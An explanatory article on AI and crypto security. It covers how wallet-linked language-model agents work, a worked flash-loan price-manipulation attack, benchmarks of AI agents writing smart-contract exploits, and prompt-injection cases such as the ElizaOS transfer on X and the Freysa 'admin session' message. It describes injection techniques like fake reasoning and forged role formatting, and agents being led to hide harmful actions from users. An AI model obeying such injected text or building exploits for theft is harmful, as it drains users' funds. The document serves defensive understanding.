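# AI-driven attacks on crypto systems: prompt injection, manipulated trading agents and automated exploits

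## Blockchains, wallets and AI agents that trade

AI-driven attacks on crypto systems come in two kinds. In a contract exploit, an attacker can use an AI system to find a flaw in the code that holds crypto assets and steal the assets through it. An attacker can also target an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as calling a tool or proposing a trade, based on the text it receives. Since late 2024, developers have connected many of these agents to cryptocurrency wallets. Anyone who can change an agent's decisions, or the system that carries them out, may be able to move money irreversibly. Understanding both kinds of attack requires some background on how a blockchain settles a payment and how an agent turns text into an action.

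### Transactions, keys and contracts

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep in identical copies. The most important one here is Ethereum, whose currency is ether (ETH). Payments do not go through a bank. The owner of an account holds a private key, a long secret number, and uses it to sign a message such as "send 2 ETH from my account to this address". The signed message is called a transaction. Every computer in the network can check that the signature matches the account without learning the key, and the transfer takes effect once the network adds the transaction to the ledger. A wallet is the software or smart contract that controls assets with such a key.

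The network only adds to the ledger. Each new batch of transactions carries a digest of the batch before it, so deleting an old payment would mean rewriting everything after it and getting the network to accept the result. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of 317 works, contrasts this with an ordinary web service. A mistaken request to a weather service gives the user a wrong forecast, whereas a mistaken transaction can lose the user's money permanently. A web service can also issue a key that covers a few functions and revoke it later, while a private key works like cash, in that whoever has it has the funds. Some token issuers can freeze an address, which may stop a thief from spending the money but does not return it.

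A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves assets by its own rules when a transaction calls it. Most crypto assets other than a chain's own currency are tokens, which exist as entries in a smart contract that records how many units each address owns. USDC, for example, is a token that its issuer, Circle, promises to redeem for one US dollar. Decentralised finance, or DeFi, consists of trading, lending and similar financial services that smart contracts run.

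A trading contract can take tokens from a wallet only after the owner signs a transaction granting it an allowance, which is permission to spend the owner's tokens up to a stated amount. Wallet software has often asked for an unlimited allowance so that users don't have to give repeated approvals. The permission outlasts the trade, so a thief who controls the contract can use it weeks later without a new signature. An attacker can therefore steal an agent's tokens by getting it to sign one bad approval, without getting it to send anything.

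Contracts also cannot directly access prices outside their own blockchain. A lending contract gets the value of a borrower's collateral from a price oracle, the source a contract or agent uses for an asset's price. Some oracles combine prices from many exchanges, and others use the price in a single pool of tokens on the chain.

Developers try all this out on a testnet, a parallel network whose coins have no market value. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues began the experiments in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) on Sepolia, an Ethereum testnet, then repeated one on the main network with real funds. Testnet results are evidence of how the software behaves, but they involve no financial loss.

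### One swap, worked through

Much on-chain trading goes through pools of tokens rather than by matching buyers with sellers. A common design, the constant-product pool, holds two tokens and lets anyone exchange one for the other as long as the product of the two balances stays the same. Real pools charge a fee, which the following example leaves out.

Suppose a pool holds 100 ETH and 300,000 USDC. The product is 30,000,000 and the quoted price is 3,000 USDC per ETH. If an agent sells 10 ETH, the pool then has 110 ETH. To keep the product the same, it must hold 30,000,000 ÷ 110, or about 272,727 USDC, so it pays the agent the remaining 27,273. At the quoted price, the agent would have received 30,000. Slippage is the gap between the expected price and the price received, here about 9%. The same sale causes less slippage in a larger pool. If the pool held 10,000 ETH and 30 million USDC, the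 agent would receive about 29,970 USDC.

The sale also changes the pool's price. With 110 ETH and 272,727 USDC in the pool, the next small trade goes through at about 2,479 USDC per ETH, some 17% lower than before, although the price of ETH elsewhere hasn't changed. Other traders will soon buy the cheap ETH and push the price back up. Until they do, a contract or an agent that uses this pool as its oracle would act on a price set by one trader.

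Transactions usually wait in a public queue before the network executes them, and a trader can pay for an earlier place. Front-running is trading ahead of someone else's visible order. For example, an attacker might see the agent's sale in the queue and sell 10 ETH first, for 27,273 USDC. The pool then holds less USDC, so the agent's sale brings in only 22,727. The attacker spends the 27,273 USDC on ETH at the new low price and gets back 11.8 ETH, a gain of 1.8 ETH at the expense of the agent's owner. The blockchain's rules allow all of this. Algithami advises treating the public queue as hostile.

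The usual protection is a slippage limit, a minimum amount the seller will accept, which is written into the transaction. If the agent had set a minimum of 27,000 USDC, the pool would have rejected the trade and the agent would have kept its ETH, less a network fee. For an agent, it matters a good deal whether the language model or other software sets that minimum.

### How an agent gets from text to an action

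Patlan and colleagues give the standard description in a line of notation. At each step the agent has a context

c = (p, d, k, h)

where p stands for the prompts that users type, d for outside data such as prices, web pages and social-media posts, k for fixed knowledge that the developer supplied, and h for the stored history of earlier interactions. The model assigns a probability to each possible sequence of actions given c, and the agent carries out the most probable one. That might be a reply, a request to a website or a call to a tool that signs a transaction. The action then changes the context, since the new conversation joins h and fresh data enter d, and the cycle starts again.

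Many crypto agents run on ElizaOS, an open-source framework that follows this pattern closely. According to *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026), one set of components puts wallet balances, price feeds and past conversation into the prompt, the model picks one of the available actions, and other components then update the memory. Trading is an optional plugin, so some ElizaOS agents cannot trade.

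The model receives all of this as one body of text, and small changes in the text can change its decisions even when nobody is attacking. The best evidence comes from DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day market in which 3,505 user-funded agents traded 12 tokens with real ETH. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), written by the system's builders, traces the path from each user's instructions to the settled trade. Before launch, the builders moved one sentence about trading fees from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first. With the model and wording unchanged, the share of the model's reasoning traces that cited fees rose from 3% to 74%. In other tests, 57% of sell decisions were based on trading rules the model had made up. Rewriting the prompt cut this to 3%. The builders made these measurements themselves,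 but they had little reason to exaggerate the faults.

How much such errors matter depends on how much the agent may do alone. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the security of agents that buy and trade, distinguish four levels:

- advisory agents, whose users take every action themselves
- supervised agents, which carry out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits
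- delegated agents, which act widely within a policy that people review from time to time
- fully autonomous agents, for which people set only goals and constraints

The authors see qualitatively new risks at the last two levels. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) is more sceptical of the word "autonomous". It argues that a wallet lets an agent transact without a person's approval but doesn't make the model any cleverer, and that the operator can still switch off the server.

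### Which agents exist, and who holds the key

Chat-driven trading bots are the simplest to use. Bankr, one of the best known, takes orders in ordinary language on X, Farcaster, Telegram and Discord. According to Privy, which supplies its wallets, a user can reply to a post with an instruction to buy $200 of a token, and Privy's wallets handle custody and signing without the user approving anything by hand. According to the documentation of Base, an Ethereum-linked blockchain that Coinbase launched, Bankr stores and manages the keys, though another page calls the same wallet "self-custodied". In either case, the service can sign a transaction when a message asks it to, so an attacker who controls the message may be able to move the money.

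Autonomous funds trade a shared treasury, and investors usually take part by buying a token tied to the fund. Truth Terminal and ai16z (later renamed Eliza) are early examples. The operator's system holds the key, and ElizaOS hides it from the model. Outsiders can see the trades on the blockchain but not whether software or a person signed them. Yu and colleagues could not establish this for any of the four projects with public addresses in their sample. DX Terminal Pro restricted the agent more tightly. Each user had a vault contract, and the agent's side could submit swaps but not withdraw funds, change settings or call other contracts. Trade size and slippage limits were outside the model.

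Exchanges and wallet companies offer wallet kits for people who want to attach money to an agent they already use. Coinbase has released several versions, starting with AgentKit in 2024, which let developers give agents wallets. Agentic Wallets followed on 11 February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. The keys stay in Coinbase's own infrastructure, and Coinbase promises caps per session and per transaction in *Introducing Agentic Wallets*. On 11 June 2026, Riley (2026) reported the latest product in *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*.

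With Coinbase for Agents, by contrast, the agent gets permission to use an exchange account, and Coinbase holds the assets. Coinbase said at launch that user-set trade limits were coming soon, and it now documents limits per order and per 24 hours. Its servers enforce these limits, and no prompt can alter them. The agent's tools cannot withdraw funds, except to make payments of up to 5 USDC to a fixed list of data providers. Orders have no cap unless the user sets one, which is a large exception because an agent that cannot withdraw funds can still trade badly.

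Other companies divide control of the key differently. MetaMask's *Design server wallets* defines a server wallet as a signer on a company's computers that signs for an agent without showing it the key. MetaMask offers one inside a sealed hardware environment, or lets users supply their own key. Circle's *Agent Wallets* split the key into two shares, so Circle cannot move funds without the user. Rival exchanges OKX and Bitget have also released agent tools, and Binance has announced plans to do so, according to Asianet Newsable's *Changpeng Zhao Promises ‘Binance-Level Brain’ For AI Agents* (2026).

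Nearly all these designs keep the key away from the model because, as Base explains, a key that appears in an agent's conversation can end up in logs or with anyone who reads the prompt history. But an agent that never sees the key can still send the signer the wrong transaction. Patlan and colleagues make this criticism of ElizaOS.

### How much money they control

| Agents | Assets | Date | Basis |
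|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | $37.5 million | December 2024 | Patlan and colleagues, from an earlier source |
| Truth Terminal | about $17,500 | 30 November 2025 | Yu and colleagues |
| All ElizaOS bots | over $25 million | 2025 | Patlan and colleagues, from an earlier source |
| ai16z / Eliza treasury | about $139,000, from a peak of $23 million | 30 November 2025 | Yu and colleagues |
| Giza, which seeks yield from users' own wallets | $6.9 million | 30 November 2025 | Yu and colleagues |
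| DX Terminal Pro | over 5,000 ETH deployed, about $20 million traded | 21-day run, published 2026 | Barton and colleagues |

These figures can't be added up to a total, because the two for Truth Terminal probably cover different holdings and the table has no row for Bankr or for the wallets of Coinbase, MetaMask and Circle. The largest recent number comes from outside DeFi. In July 2026, Robinhood, a US brokerage, reported nearly 100,000 agent trading accounts and more than $100 million in custody. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) points out that the account number is the company's own count of opened accounts, which may not be active.

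Headlines about a multi-billion-dollar agent sector refer to the market value that speculators gave the agents' tokens. The tokens of DeFi investment agents were together worth over $3 billion at their peak, but an attacker could have taken far less than that by misleading an agent. The ai16z token alone peaked at $2.7 billion, while the fund's treasury never exceeded $23 million. Only three of the ten projects that Yu and colleagues examined actively traded pooled money.

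### From a piece of text to a signed transaction

When a user tells a trading agent to sell 10 ETH for USDC, the order passes through several steps, and an attacker can interfere at each one.

1. The message arrives as p. Someone else who can write to the agent may pass for its owner, or type an instruction that the model follows anyway. This is direct prompt injection.
2. The software gathers d: prices, news, posts, perhaps the output of another bot. An attacker can hide an instruction there (indirect prompt injection), or plant a false headline or a distorted price that the agent acts on while obeying all its own rules.
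3. It adds k, the developer's fixed instructions and settings. A thief who gets into the operator's control panel can rewrite them.
4. It retrieves h. False entries in the history reach the model as the agent's own past.
5. The combined text goes to the model, sometimes through a routing service that passes requests to several model providers. Whoever controls the router can alter the reply on its way back.
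6. The reply names a tool and its inputs, for instance a pool, an amount and a minimum return. A compromised tool can do something other than what its description promises.
7. Ordinary code checks the request against spending limits, balances and perhaps an allowlist, a fixed list of addresses to which the wallet may send or grant anything. Where the operator left a check out, a bad request goes straight through.
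8. The signer signs. A thief who has stolen the key can start here and ignore the agent altogether.
9. The transaction waits in the queue, where others can front-run it. The state of the blockchain may also have changed since the check, a problem known as state drift.
10. The contract executes the trade. If its code has a flaw, or its price oracle is open to manipulation, the money can go even though the user, the agent and the signer all did their parts correctly.

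## Smart-contract exploits and AI systems that find them

A contract exploit is a theft that uses a flaw in a smart contract's code or in the on-chain data the contract relies on. Attackers sign valid transactions with their own key, and the contract pays out because its rules, as written, allow it. In a theft that uses a stolen signing key, the contract's code may have no fault, and the thief sends it commands in the owner's name. AI helps more directly with exploits because an agent can read a contract's code on the public blockchain but cannot find a private key there.

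### Types of flaw

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 541 past thefts by the mistake that made each one possible. Arithmetic errors account for 32%, reliance on a price that an attacker can distort for 23%, missing access checks for 18%, unchecked caller input for 17% and reentrancy for 9%.

Balancer, a trading service, lost over $120 million in November 2025 because its code rounded in the wrong direction, according to Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who studied AI-written exploits in a research programme with Anthropic. Other exploits rely on missing access checks. The contract behind a token named sgETH had a function for transferring ownership that didn't check who was calling it, so anyone could become its administrator and then create new tokens. SafeMoon, another token, didn't check its callers' input, so anyone could destroy tokens in someone else's account.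 One attacker made $8.6 million from this flaw.

A reentrancy attack exploits the order in which a contract carries out its steps. Suppose a contract holds many users' deposits and processes a withdrawal by first sending the user their ETH and then setting their balance to zero. If the user is itself a smart contract, receiving the ETH triggers its code, which can request another withdrawal before the balance changes. The records still show the full deposit, so the contract pays again. The usual fix is to update the balance before sending the ETH.

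### One price manipulation, worked through

Distorting a price usually takes a large sum, which a flash loan can supply. A blockchain transaction takes effect as a whole or not at all, so a lender's contract can lend money without collateral on condition that the borrower repays it before the transaction ends. If the borrower fails to repay, the network reverses the whole transaction, including the loan.

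Take the pool from the earlier example, with 100 ETH and 300,000 USDC, and leave out fees. Suppose a lending contract uses this pool as its price oracle and lends up to 75% of the value of any collateral. In one transaction, the attacker does the following:

1. They borrow 300,000 USDC as a flash loan.
2. They spend it all on ETH in the pool. The pool now has 600,000 USDC, and to keep the product at 30,000,000 it must hold 50 ETH. The attacker receives the other 50.
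3. They deposit the 50 ETH with the lending contract. The pool's price is now 600,000 ÷ 50, or 12,000 USDC per ETH, so the lender values the deposit at 600,000 and lends 450,000.
4. They repay the 300,000 and keep 150,000.

The lender is left with 50 ETH, worth 150,000 USDC on other markets, and a 450,000 USDC loan that nobody will repay. It has lost 300,000 USDC, twice what the attacker gained. The other half goes to traders who see ETH selling at 12,000 USDC in the pool and sell 50 ETH there for 300,000 USDC, which pushes the price back down.

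The attack works only if the attacker can move the price far enough. Let R be the USDC in the pool and B the amount borrowed. At the distorted price, the ETH the attacker buys appears to be worth B(1 + B/R), so the lender advances 0.75 × B(1 + B/R). That exceeds B only if B is more than a third of R, which is 100,000 USDC in this example. With 30 million USDC in the pool, the attacker would need more than 10 million. A deep pool still protects the lender less than it seems to, because a flash loan can be very large and the attacker risks little more than a network fee. Lenders get better protection from a price averaged over time or across several exchanges. A flash loan must be repaid within one transaction, so an attacker trying to shift an average would have to use their own money and hold the price up while other traders sold into it.

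### How an agent builds an exploit

Security researchers had automated part of this work before they had language models. A fuzzer, for example, runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any of them break it. Automated exploit generation, as *Beyond Detection* (2026) defines it, also produces a working attack to prove that the flaw can be exploited. For a smart contract, that attack is a sequence of transactions with a measurable effect.

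Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, built an agent called A1 that generates smart-contract exploits with an off-the-shelf language model. A1 gives the model the target contract's address and a block number, which serves as a date. The model can call tools to fetch the source code, recover the settings the developer chose when deploying the contract, read its current balances and strip out comments. The model writes its attack as a small contract.

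The software runs that contract on a fork, a private copy of the blockchain at the chosen block, so real funds are not affected. The test account starts with 100,000 ETH and millions in dollar tokens, so the agent doesn't need a flash loan. The software then converts any gains into ETH, charges the account for any token balance that has fallen, and checks whether a profit remains. If not, the model receives the error message and an execution trace and tries again, with five attempts in total.

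In the sgETH theft, feedback from failed attempts helped A1 succeed on its third try. It first tried to appoint itself as an issuer of new tokens, but the contract rejected the call because the account lacked the required role. A1 then used the unprotected ownership function to get that role and created the tokens, but it could not sell them because no pool on the chain traded sgETH at the time. On the third attempt, it redeemed the new tokens through the project's withdrawal contract and gained 2.36 ETH.

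Gervais and Zhou ran A1 on 36 thefts from April 2021 to April 2025, using six models twice each. At least one run succeeded on 26 thefts. OpenAI's o3-pro, the strongest model, produced a working exploit in 54% of its runs, compared with 14% on the first attempt. Its runs cost $3.59 each on average, or about $6.60 per working exploit counting failed runs. The two cheapest models cost $0.03 a run and succeeded in 15% and 18% of runs. On 27 thefts from an earlier fuzzing benchmark, A1 solved 17 and ItyFuzz, an established fuzzer, solved 10. A1 did worst on thefts that needed time to pass between transactions and on tokens with unusual accounting, where an attack depends on an exact order of steps and carefully chosen amounts.

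### Later benchmarks

Xiao and colleagues published SCONE-bench in December 2025. Two months later, OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, with results reported in OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026). In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) repeated parts of that test and added a set of recent thefts. CyberChainBench followed in June. The benchmarks differed greatly in how much help the agents got.

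| Test | Targets | What the agent had | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench (Xiao and colleagues) | 405 contracts that attackers exploited in 2020–2025 | Source code, test funds of 1,000,000 ETH or BNB, 60 minutes, best of eight tries | 207 contracts, by ten models together |
| EVMbench, exploit part (OpenAI) | Flaws from past audits, mostly public competitions | A clean local blockchain holding the flawed contracts | 71.0%, by GPT-5.3-Codex |
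| Recent thefts (Peng and colleagues) | 22 thefts after mid-February 2026 | A copy of the chain one block before the theft, six hours, no hints | No success in 110 attempts by five agents |
| CyberChainBench, exploit part (Huang and colleagues) | 200 past thefts | A copy of the chain, the type of flaw, the faulty function, 30 minutes | 43.7% of the original thief's profit on average, by GPT-5.5 |

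In the SCONE-bench result that attracted most attention, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together produced exploits for 19 of 34 contracts (56%) that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. These exploits were worth up to $4.6 million in simulated funds. A year earlier, the best models had exploited 2% of the contracts, for $5,000. Xiao and colleagues calculate that the simulated money taken doubled every 1.3 months. I put little weight on that rate because two contracts accounted for 92% of the money, and Xiao and colleagues found that the amount taken depended mainly on how much the contract held and had no meaningful link to the exploit's complexity. The rise in the share of contracts exploited is better evidence of progress.

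GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on EVMbench, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which OpenAI released about six months earlier. OpenAI did not give a cost per attempt in its announcement. Peng and colleagues' version of the test had only 24 flaws in its exploit part, so a single flaw moves the score by about four percentage points. In their tests, GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 41% and 50%, depending on how long they let it reason, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 61%. OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits smart contracts, reviewed the dataset and reported that at least four of the flaws labelled as high severity cannot be exploited in practice.

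EVMbench concluded that finding a flaw is hard and exploiting it is comparatively easy. Peng and colleagues' tests on recent thefts suggest the opposite. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 gradable cases, yet none of the five agents turned any flaw into a profitable attack. The agents spent most of their six hours reading code and querying the chain, gave up after repeated failures, or could not link the approvals, loans and trades into one working sequence. Zhou works for BlockSec, a security firm, and Peng was an intern there, so they have some interest in showing that human auditors remain necessary. However, the thefts are public, and anyone can repeat the test.

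CyberChainBench's results probably differ so sharply from this because its agents had more help. Each was given the faulty function and the type of flaw, and could call a tool that reported the profit from each attempt. The models were also a few months newer. Without those hints, the study's best agent identified the faulty function and the type of flaw in 37.5% of cases. A GPT-5.5 exploit attempt cost $2.39. Claude Opus 4.7 did almost as well as GPT-5.5, at 42.3%, for $4.45, and DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 36.6% for $0.37.

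Anthropic has since reported that its own Claude Mythos Preview outperformed every other model the company tested on an updated version of SCONE-bench, which Anthropic helped develop. Scores for models released since the summer of 2026 do not appear to be public, so the figures above may well understate what the strongest systems can do now.

### From benchmark scores to stolen money

Nearly all these tests use contracts that attackers have already exploited. A real attacker doesn't know which contracts have flaws and has to pay for searches that find nothing. A model's training data may also include a public account of the theft it is supposed to work out.

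Gervais and Zhou tested whether the models were relying on memory by deleting every function from eight of the older contracts and asking the models to name the flaw. The models mostly could not, which led Gervais and Zhou to conclude that memorisation affected only a few well-known cases. But one of those cases is Uranium, a theft from April 2021. With the functions gone, o3-pro and o3 still confidently named its flaw, and they were the only models that had exploited it in the main test. Uranium accounts for $8.59 million of A1's $9.33 million in total takings, so the dollar figure is much less reliable than the success rate.

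Huang and colleagues compared models' exploit scores on thefts before 2025 with their scores on later thefts, which the researchers believe postdate the training data of every model tested. Opus 4.7's score fell only from 44.9% to 38.8%. But Xiao and colleagues put the training cutoff of the older Opus 4.5 at June 2025, so Opus 4.7 had probably seen reports of some of the later thefts. The comparison therefore probably understates how much its score drops on thefts it has not seen.

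The best evidence on unknown flaws comes from a sweep that Xiao and colleagues ran on 3 October 2025. They started with the 9.4 million contracts deployed over the previous six months on BNB Smart Chain, an Ethereum-compatible blockchain, and kept the 2,849 tokens that had published source code, recent trades and at least $1,000 available for trading. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each examined every token once, in simulation, and each found two unreported flaws, worth $3,694 together. In one contract, a function meant only to calculate a user's rewards also credited them to whoever called it. The other contract let any caller name themselves as the recipient of trading fees if the token's creator had left that field empty.

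GPT-5's sweep of 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, and found two exploits worth an average of $1,847, for a profit of $218 before staff and server costs. In Gervais and Zhou's economic model, scanning is profitable if ρV is greater than c, where ρ is the share of contracts with a usable flaw, V is the average amount an exploit brings in and c is the cost of one scan. In the sweep, ρV was about $1.30, just above the $1.22 cost. Gervais and Zhou then add a rival with the same tool who gets there first half the time, which cuts the average revenue to $0.65 a scan, so the attacker loses money.

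I don't think this is very reassuring. Better models will find flaws that GPT-5 missed, and an attacker could skip more of the contracts that aren't worth scanning. Xiao and colleagues estimate that the tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by about 22% with each generation of Claude models. One vulnerable contract holding a lot of money would also change the result, since at $3 a scan, a $100,000 theft would pay for about 33,000 more scans.

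Simulated profits may be too high because the agent has no competitors on a private copy of the chain. On a live chain, someone could copy the attack and front-run it, or other trades could change the pool first. The profits may be too low if the agent misses some of the money available. A1 took only about $10,000 from SafeMoon, while the real thief took $8.6 million. On a contract called FPC, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by attacking every pool that listed the vulnerable token.

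Attackers may also have trouble getting the strongest models to cooperate. Huang and colleagues had special access that ordinary customers would not get, with safety filters switched off where the provider had them. However, DeepSeek's score suggests that this obstacle is limited, because people can run its published model weights on their own computers.

### Has a live theft used AI in this way?

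None of these benchmark studies traces a live theft to an exploit that an AI agent wrote. In the closest case, a real attacker drained about $1,000 through the flaw in the fee contract four days after the agents in the sweep found it. Xiao and colleagues describe the attacker as independent but do not report what tools the attacker used. They also presume that skilled people carried out the thefts of 2025.

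A blockchain records a transaction but not how the sender came to write it, so it cannot show whether a thief used AI. Proof would have to come from a model provider's logs, the thief's own files or a confession. A fast attack on an obscure contract is consistent with an AI scanner, but also with a fuzzer or a person who reads new contracts for a living. In these studies, the only evidence that AI has been used in live contract thefts is therefore capability and motive.

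### Defenders with the same tools

Anyone can also use the same agents to protect a contract. Gervais and Zhou worry that the incentives favour theft, since a defender who reports a flaw typically earns a bounty of about 10% of the amount at risk, while an attacker takes all of it. If scans cost $3 each, one contract in 1,000 has a usable flaw and a rival gets to the flaw first half the time, an attacker breaks even when the average exploit is worth $6,000. A bounty hunter breaks even only when it is worth $60,000.

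That comparison applies to outsiders who search thousands of contracts for a reward. A project's own developers have the full amount at stake and only one contract to check, so a scan is easily worth a few dollars. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend scanning before deployment, but they warn against relying on it because the best agent in their repeat of EVMbench missed more than half the known flaws. They also left false alarms, which take up a human auditor's time, out of their scoring.

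Contracts are much harder to defend after deployment. Huang and colleagues collected 541 contracts, of which only 153 let the owner replace the code. Even where a repair was possible, GPT-5.5 produced one that stopped the theft and kept the contract working for legitimate users in only 23.4% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of the attacks but met both conditions only 1.1% of the time, because its repairs usually shut out ordinary users too. Gervais and Zhou estimate that o3-pro has a 46.5% chance of producing an exploit before the real thief strikes if it starts as soon as the flaw appears, but only 27% if it starts a day later and 21% if it starts a week later.

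The developers of the faulty rewards contract from the sweep never answered Xiao and colleagues' warning. An anonymous volunteer took the money before an attacker could and returned it to its owners.

Scanning agents also have a weakness that fuzzers lack. The model reads the contract's source code as text, and an attacker may have written that text. Gervais and Zhou acknowledge that a line stating that the contract is secure could mislead A1, and leave the problem for future work.

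## Prompt injection against an agent that controls a wallet

A misleading comment in a contract's code can make a scanning agent miss a flaw, but a stranger's text can make an agent that controls a wallet send the stranger money. Prompt injection is text that an agent treats as an instruction even though the sender has no authority to give it one. The injection is direct if the attacker types it to the agent, and indirect if the attacker places it in material the agent reads.

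Patlan and colleagues write both attacks as a change to the context c = (p, d, k, h). If δ is the attacker's text and ⊕ means inserting it, a direct injection turns the context into

c* = (p ⊕ δ, d, k, h)

and an indirect injection turns it into

c* = (p, d ⊕ δ, k, h)

The attacker wants to make the model likely to take an action the user never authorised, such as a transfer to the attacker's address. A direct injection requires a way to message the agent. An indirect injection only requires getting text into something the agent reads, like a web page, social-media post or token description. Neither requires the private key, the operator's password or a flaw in any contract.

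### Instructions and data in one sequence

A language model reads its context as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. That sequence includes the developer's rules, the owner's order and the text of a web page. Markers usually show where each part begins, and developers train their models to obey the developer over the user and to treat web pages only as information. Trained models strongly tend to do this, but every token still affects the prediction, so a sentence on a web page can make a transfer more likely if it resembles the instructions the model learned to follow.

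Databases have a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. Today's general-purpose language models have no equivalent safeguard, partly because users want them to follow instructions in the text they read. For example, a user may ask an agent to follow the steps in a setup guide that a stranger wrote.

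Attackers often imitate the parts of the context that a model trusts most. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents. The technique with the highest success rate was fake reasoning, written to look like the model's own thoughts. Other participants forged the formatting that separates one speaker from another. Zico Kolter of Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, describes newer attacks as long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions (iAfrica, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but defenders are getting much better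 at blocking it in specific cases.

### Jailbreaks and confidence tricks

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats jailbreaks separately from prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to provide harmful help that its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Such a request is harmful no matter who makes it. In a prompt injection, the problem is who makes the request. "Send 0.001 ETH to this address" is a normal order from a wallet's owner but an attempted theft from a stranger, so a filter that looks for dangerous content won't catch the theft. The methods overlap, and Patlan and colleagues use the word "jailbreaks" for direct injections.

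A prompt injection may contain a false claim but doesn't need one, since a model may follow a sentence simply because it is worded as an instruction. Tricking a human treasurer usually means making them believe something false, for example that an invoice is genuine. A suspicious treasurer can also phone the supplier, and will probably remember the trick the next day, while an agent does either only if its developer has built that in. Attackers can also deceive an agent with false information, such as an invented headline, but that is information injection rather than prompt injection.

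### A request on X

Patlan and colleagues tried a very simple injection on ElizaOS. They connected an agent to an X account, gave it a wallet on the Sepolia testnet and set it to post and answer replies. Then they posted a reply asking it to transfer 0.001 ETH to "my other account" at a given address, and the agent made the transfer. When they repeated the request for Ethereum's main network, the agent sent real ETH worth a few dollars.

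Patlan and colleagues class this as an indirect injection because replies on X are part of the outside data d. It could equally count as direct, since the replies were addressed to the agent. The distinction is unclear on a public platform, where an owner and a stranger can write to the agent through the same channel. A later theft involving the chatbot Grok and the trading bot Bankr also depended on who may give a bot orders.

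Hiding the private key from the model did not help, because the model still decided when to call the wallet plugin, and the plugin did not check whether the request came from the owner. The agent was a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority.

One remedy was to remove the plugin's ability to send funds, but that leaves the agent of little use for moving or trading crypto. Patlan and colleagues instead wrapped outside text in tags and told the model to treat everything inside them as untrusted data. This stopped the attack, but they report no success rate with or without the tags, so the experiment shows only that one wording of the attack worked before the change and failed after it. The tags are themselves text that the model has to interpret, and they stopped working if the owner had recently made a genuine transfer through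 another channel, because the agent's stored history then made the stranger's request look normal.

CrAIBench, a crypto benchmark by the same researchers, gave a similar result on a larger scale. Prompt injections almost never succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the four models tested, but false memories still worked on it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The injections were fixed texts, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would handle an attacker who rewrites a failed message and tries again.

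### Freysa

In November 2024, the developers of an AI agent called Freysa gave it a prize pool, instructed it never to transfer the money, and invited the public to talk it into paying out. According to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, the game's code and the agent's system prompt were public. The first message cost $10, the price rose 0.78% with each later message, and 70% of the fees went into the pool.

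Many players failed. Some posed as security auditors who had found an urgent flaw, as Bitcoinist reports, and others argued that a transfer would not break the rules or looked for loopholes in the prompt. The 482nd message, from a player called p0pular.eth, succeeded. The player claimed to be opening a new session from an administrator's terminal and told the agent not to use its standard refusals. The player also redefined approveTransfer, the function that released the prize, as a function for accepting incoming money, then offered to donate $100. Accepting a donation broke no rule, so the agent called approveTransfer and paid out the whole pool of about 13.19 ETH. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* reports a prize of $47,316.05 and 195 players.

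The attack worked because the model's interpretation of the function depended on text that the player could add to, while the function's code stayed the same.

It is debatable whether this was an attack, because the players had permission to try and paid for every message, and the rules let the winner keep the money. The winning message still fits the definition of a direct prompt injection, because the player was entitled to talk to the agent but had no authority to reset its instructions. Freysa is good evidence that the technique can move real money, but it doesn't show how often criminals use it, because the prize and the public prompt attracted people who wanted to break the agent, while the fee discouraged mass attempts. The last message cost $449.22, so it was worth sending only if the player thought the chance of winning was above 0.95%.

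### Success rates against 2026 models

Dziemian and colleagues studied a competition with 41 scenarios, each of which gave an agent a legitimate task. Participants wrote one piece of material that the agent would read, such as an email. In 32 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. Seven scenarios tested only the action and two only the answer. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It averaged 4.8% in scenarios where the agent called tools, the setting closest to a wallet agent, and 2.5% in coding scenarios.

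Participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers seldom know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for a single exchange. Patlan and colleagues had found that stronger models resisted better, but they tested only four. Across the 13 models in Dziemian and colleagues' study, the link between scores on a difficult science exam and resistance to injection was weak and could easily be due to chance.

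Gray Swan has since collected strong attacks from later rounds into a benchmark, which estimates the chance that at least one of up to 15 attempts succeeds in a scenario. Anthropic used it to test Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and OpenAI used it to test GPT-6 Astra in September. Gray Swan also publishes its own comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. iAfrica and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report its results.

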